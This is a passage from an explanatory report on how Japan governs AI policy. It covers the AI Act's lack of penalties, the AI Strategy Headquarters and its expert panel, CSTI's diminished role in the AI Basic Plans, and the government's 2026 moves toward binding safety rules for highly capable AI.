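The drafters foresaw part of this problem, and their sample outline of the AI Basic Plan includes cooperation with other command-tower councils. It also helps that the same ministers sit on several of these bodies and that the STI Secretariat serves both CSTI and the headquarters. Overlap with digital policy may be harder to manage, because the Digital Agency coordinates that field and the AI Act left the agency's duties unchanged.

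The new structure did not solve the shortage of expertise either, because moving AI to a more senior group of ministers does not give the officials who support them more technical knowledge. CSIS describes a Cabinet Office that relies on short-term staff, mostly from the communications and economy ministries, which have most of the government's limited AI expertise.

### A law without penalties

Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. The Japan News reported that the government could investigate companies and publicly name those that used AI unscrupulously. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so the government would have to treat doing so as a form of "information" or as one of the "other necessary measures" that the article allows.

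The Act does not require companies to notify the government about advanced AI systems or report on them. The ruling party's AI project team had outlined a stricter law in February 2024 that would have required both, according to CSIS.

One criticism is that voluntary rules miss the people most likely to cause harm. CSIS points out that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that malicious users ignore them. At the December 2024 meeting, a member who spoke about consumer protection called for strict legal regulation of AI fraud. Another wanted ministries to enforce existing law on AI uses such as recruitment, and the Cabinet Office to push ministries that were slow to act.

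The public also seemed to want more protection. In a KPMG survey that the government cited in its *Outline of the AI Bill* (2025), 77% of respondents in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. But the government had other figures that supported light regulation. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, against $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI.

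The interim report gives the fullest reply to the critics. Its experts accepted that penalties make rules more effective. But penalties can also hold back an industry, and lawmakers need time to define exactly what to forbid, while AI changes quickly. The experts thought Japanese companies were especially careful to obey the law and might avoid useful projects if the rules were too strict. They wanted binding regulation only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work. They also expected a written duty to influence companies even without a penalty.

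Existing law still applies to AI. The interim report cites criminal cases in Japan involving a face-swapped sexual video, a computer virus made with generative AI, and a fraud that used an AI-generated woman. People who commit such crimes already face punishment, which answers much of the criticism about malicious users.

The reply is weaker for risks that no law covers. The interim report lists the main laws that apply to each type of AI risk. For the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a wide range of tasks as well as people), it lists "none". If a developer took such risks without breaking another law, the government could investigate and give advice, but it could not use the AI Act to make the developer stop.

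Another difficulty is that foreign companies provide many of the generative AI services used in Japan, and the experts recognised that some of these companies might be hard to reach. The experts suggested that the government consider rules that clearly included them. Article 7 is broad enough to cover foreign companies but does not mention them.

The Diet passed a law without penalties, but committees in both houses attached resolutions on how the government should apply it. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding. The lower house Cabinet Committee's *Supplementary Resolution* (2025), dated 24 April, made human dignity a precondition for developing and using AI, citing the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* of 2019. It called for research on alignment, or making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims. It also called on the government to consider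 AI's benefits as well as its risks, teach people to use it properly, and support Japanese-language models. The upper house committee's resolution repeated the points on dignity, alignment and benefits.

The lower house committee was firmest on deepfake pornography, especially images of children. It wanted strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and more requests to websites to remove illegal material. It also asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results.

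The Act leaves room for tougher rules. A supplementary article requires the government to review how the law is working, taking account of developments abroad, and to act if necessary. The drafters explained in the January paper that this could include new legislation if risks emerged that were not yet apparent.

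## Who decides AI policy now, and what is left to CSTI?

The AI Strategy Headquarters has led Japan's AI policy since September 2025, and CSTI has no formal part in drafting or adopting the AI Basic Plan. While the government was writing the first plan, CSTI's expert members heard about it in a 22-minute meeting.

CSTI still advises on the national science plan and research budgets, which both affect AI research. The STI Secretariat serves both CSTI and the headquarters. Since October 2026, the headquarters has shared AI policy with a new council on AI and digital reform.

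### The bodies around the headquarters

The headquarters started work on 12 September 2025 and held its fifth meeting on 10 July 2026. It meets too rarely to prepare its own decisions, so on its first day it set up a panel of experts and a conference of officials to do this.

The AI expert panel has 16 members, and Yutaka Matsuo is again the chair. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the CSTI briefing, an official explained that all eight members of the old AI Strategy Council stayed on and that the government added specialists, some of them from the study group behind the AI Act. The new members include Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese AI company Sakana AI. Nobody on the membership list represents CSTI.

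The AI Strategy Promotion Conference coordinates the ministries. It is separate from the similarly named Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. Its members are about 40 senior officials from bodies including the National Security Secretariat, the police, the casino regulator and the Imperial Household Agency. Under the headquarters' decision of 12 September 2025, the minister for AI strategy chairs the conference, the head of the STI Secretariat is the deputy, and the secretariat handles administration.

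STI Secretariat officials also staff the expert panel, and the secretariat's AI policy office writes discussion papers, such as its April 2026 paper on revising the AI Basic Plan. The secretariat is therefore involved at every stage before the ministers decide.

Ministers have also linked science and AI policy. Minoru Kiuchi was science minister in June 2025 and AI minister that September. Kimi Onoda, the next AI minister, was also science minister. Toshiharu Furukawa was in charge of AI strategy by October 2026.

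### How the first AI Basic Plan went past CSTI

The expert panel first met on 19 September 2025, a week after the headquarters started work. On 4 November it discussed an outline of the plan for two hours, and the Cabinet Office's minutes record the views of all 16 members.

The panel's members disagreed most about numerical targets. Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, wanted targets for each generation's use of AI. Others feared that organisations would adopt AI only to meet a number. Arisa Ema preferred to count useful examples that organisations had shared, and the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka wanted indicators that the government could change if they proved unhelpful. Matsuo concluded that the panel broadly supported the outline, and the members agreed to set up six working groups.

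The outline of the AI plan came before CSTI on 20 November. Six of the council's expert members attended the meeting, which ran from 9:55 to 10:17. Onoda opened by praising their work on the next science plan, then left for other business before the AI item. An STI Secretariat official summarised the AI Act, the outline and the panel's opinions. The official said the draft would go back to the panel, then to the headquarters and the Cabinet, but did not mention a return to CSTI. The chair then closed the public session.

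The minutes contain no questions or comments from CSTI's experts on the plan, but they cover only the public part of the meeting, so the experts may have discussed it in private. Even so, the timing left CSTI little influence, since another group of experts had already debated the outline and would see the draft again.

The panel held its third meeting on 5 December, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The headquarters considered the plan on 19 December, and the Cabinet adopted it on 23 December.

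The panel had some influence on the text. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had wanted the government to use foreign budgets and staffing as benchmarks for the AI Safety Institute. The draft plan that went to the headquarters used the British institute as the benchmark, with its staff of over 200 and initial budget of £100 million (about 20 billion yen). It also promised to double the Japanese institute's staff immediately.

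The experts were less successful on other points. Ema and Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre for international AI experts, objected to the phrase "counter-offensive" as a description of Japan's AI strategy. Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it, and Harayama thought it made Japan look as if it were trying to catch up. The phrase stayed as a heading. Harayama also wanted the plan to cover emotional manipulation and dependence on AI, but the draft mentioned only dependence.

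### What the two plans contain

The first plan responded to Japan's slow adoption of AI. In the November briefing, the official said that 27% of individuals in Japan used generative AI in 2024, up from 9% a year earlier, compared with 70% to 80% in the United States and China. Japan had also fallen from 12th to 14th in the world for private AI investment.

The government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan has four pillars: using AI, developing it in Japan, making it trustworthy, and changing work and society so that people can work with it. Wider use is meant to reveal problems and produce data that Japanese developers can use to build better AI. Because the technology changes quickly, the government decided to revise the plan every year for the time being.

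Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked on 19 December 2025 for investment targets, institutional reforms and a data strategy by the summer. The Cabinet made the first revision within seven months, adopting the second plan on 14 July 2026.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the four pillars but puts more weight on "vertical AI" and "physical AI". Vertical AI is designed for a particular industry or type of work, such as shipbuilding or nursing care. Physical AI acts in the real world, for example through robots or self-driving cars. The government expects vertical AI to come first and to collect experienced workers' knowledge as data that physical AI can later use. This strategy relies on Japan's strengths in manufacturing instead of trying to outspend American and Chinese developers on general-purpose models.

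The government expects public and private investment by fiscal 2040 to reach 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI and 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI, particularly robots, according to the Japanese draft of the second plan. It expects another 68 trillion yen for the semiconductors behind such systems. These long-term projections include private money, so they are a poor guide to what the government itself will spend.

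The plan's other measures include an AI summit in Japan and wider use of GENAI, an AI service for about 180,000 government employees. The government also intends to re-examine the 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which both plans cite.

JANE's *AI Basic Plan Draft Comments* (2026), from a Japanese business federation, criticised details of the second draft. The government wanted to help Japanese AI companies by buying their products, but JANE argued that the government's purchasing rules kept start-ups out because they required a long track record and were designed for one-off purchases within a single year. It wanted officials to begin with small trials and expand those that worked. JANE also feared that unclear rules on using personal data for AI, and on the fines for breaking them, would discourage legitimate projects.

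Another weakness is that the government is still working out how to measure success. Both plans promise benchmarks and monitoring. But in October 2026 a working group still had to review the indicators and expected to settle them by the end of March 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents a Draft Picture of "AX" in 2030* (2026), a news report on the panel's papers.

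### The Article 13 guidelines

The headquarters adopted the guidelines required by Article 13 of the AI Act on 19 December 2025, the same day it took up the first plan. The November outline recommended human-centred AI, privacy, security, fair competition and AI literacy, with precautions in proportion to the risk. It recommended that developers and businesses that use AI pay particular attention to transparency, accountability and safety.

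The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) warns companies against ignoring them, because together with the ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business* they set the practical standard of conduct, which the Act does not specify. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the expert panel, had pointed out that some wording in the draft differed from the business guidelines for no clear reason. He wanted the government to explain or remove the differences.

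### What CSTI keeps

CSTI keeps the powers it had before the AI Act, including its role in the STI Basic Plan and its control of the SIP research programme. In November 2025, Onoda told CSTI's experts that they were discussing the seventh STI Basic Plan intensively. Their discussions were part of drafting that plan, but not the AI Basic Plan.

The science plan and the AI plan overlap most on "AI for Science", the use of AI throughout research to speed up discovery. Hiroaki Kitano told the AI expert panel that this field could determine a country's strength, because the first countries to automate discovery might take all the gains. Harayama wanted the goal to be a win for science rather than for Japan.

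The second AI plan has the education ministry lead on AI for Science. The ministry is to support researchers who use AI, expand shared computing power and build a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. CSTI can influence this work through the science plan and by advising on research spending. It has less influence over investment in vertical AI, for which the headquarters is preparing a separate strategy for each field.

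Chapter 4 of the second plan has one sentence on how the AI plan relates to other national plans. In it, the government promises to coordinate them, naming the STI Basic Plan and the main digital plan as examples. It does not specify who should settle a conflict or which plan should take priority. The same chapter gives the headquarters and the Promotion Conference the central role in carrying out the AI plan, with advice from the expert panel, and gives CSTI no role.

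The shared secretariat may matter more in practice than this sentence, because its officials can notice a conflict between the plans early. That helps keep the plans consistent, but it doesn't give CSTI's experts a say in AI policy.

### Towards binding rules for advanced AI

The government is now preparing to add obligations and penalties to the AI Act. At the headquarters in July 2026, Takaichi said the government would review the Act and related rules so it could evaluate highly capable AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She also promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and to create a government team comparable to those of other countries, with outside technical specialists.

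A seven-member working group under the AI expert panel began discussing the legal changes on 28 October. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on its outline of 18 November describes these main elements:

- Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm.
- The government could demand information, recommend safety measures and issue orders.
- Penalties would apply to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, but not to the development or use of AI as such.
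- The AI Safety Institute would have a larger role.

The rules would cover AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could cause serious disruption. They would also apply to foreign providers whose services had a certain level of use in Japan. The working group was reluctant to put the same duties on companies that only build another provider's AI into their own products.

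The outline's practical reason for the change is that some companies, which it does not name, had refused to cooperate when the government used Article 16 of the AI Act to investigate AI risks. This is evidence that a written duty to cooperate is not enough without a penalty.

AI companies disagreed about how far the law should go. At the working group's second meeting, on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules and government oversight for the developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed obligations that would apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the law to apply equally to foreign services so that the burden would not fall only on domestic companies.

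The proposal would let the government order a developer to act, a power the present Act does not provide. Before penalizing a company that neglected safety, officials would have to find the problem and tell the company to fix it, which is difficult without strong technical staff. The outline does not specify how capable an AI system must be to fall under the rules or how large the penalties would be.

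By 29 November the government had settled the main points of the amendment, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site ITHome. They included mandatory safety measures, reports of serious incidents and penalties for companies that did not comply.

The AI Safety Institute would provide much of the technical knowledge. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and tests the safety of AI models. Japan was the third country to create such an institute, after Britain and the United States, but the official who briefed CSTI admitted it was very small by comparison. The second plan calls for the institute to recruit more specialists, actively evaluate highly capable AI that could threaten national security, and collect information on incidents and weaknesses. It also calls for a way to ensure that the institute's findings lead to changes in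 rules and ministries' work.

### A new council on AI and digital reform

The second plan promises a stronger secretariat for the headquarters, which should mean more resources for the STI Secretariat. But it also gives some of the coordination to others. It calls for the government to set up an AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat and to reorganise a council on digital reform.

On 20 October 2026 the Cabinet replaced that council with the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI and digital reform. Akinai reported that eight ministers fill its 13 ministerial seats, because several hold more than one post.

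The new council's main subject is "AI transformation", or AX, which means redesigning work and services around AI. At its first meeting, on 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked for a picture of life and work after AX in 2030, principles for changing regulations, and a plan to speed up the use of AI, all by the end of the year. He also told Furukawa to proceed with revising the AI Act and strengthening the AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

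Four days later, the AI expert panel worked on the picture of 2030. In its paper for the meeting, the STI Secretariat suggested that people should receive the public support they need without having to apply for it, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The Secretariat also cited a 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, in which 46.8% of those in information and communications said their employer was using or testing generative AI, compared with only 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare. The panel's results are to go into the council's year-end summary and then into a third AI Basic Plan, around June 2027.

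The headquarters' experts are therefore also preparing material for the new council. The council has its own expert panel, which first met at the Digital Agency on 24 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the panel's main topics were how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI could do, and who should be responsible for contracts that AI agents make. The panel planned to agree on basic principles for regulation by the end of the year.

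This arrangement brings in the ministers for digital policy and regulatory reform, whose help the government needs to change rules on medicine, transport or professional licences. But it also makes it less clear who is in charge. At the council's first meeting, outside experts asked the government to clarify which body was the command tower for regulation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Minutes of the AI Reform Council's First Meeting Reveal Nine Experts' Remarks* (2026). In a related request to the AI expert panel on 26 October, Murakami asked the government to give real authority to the command tower that coordinates the ministries.
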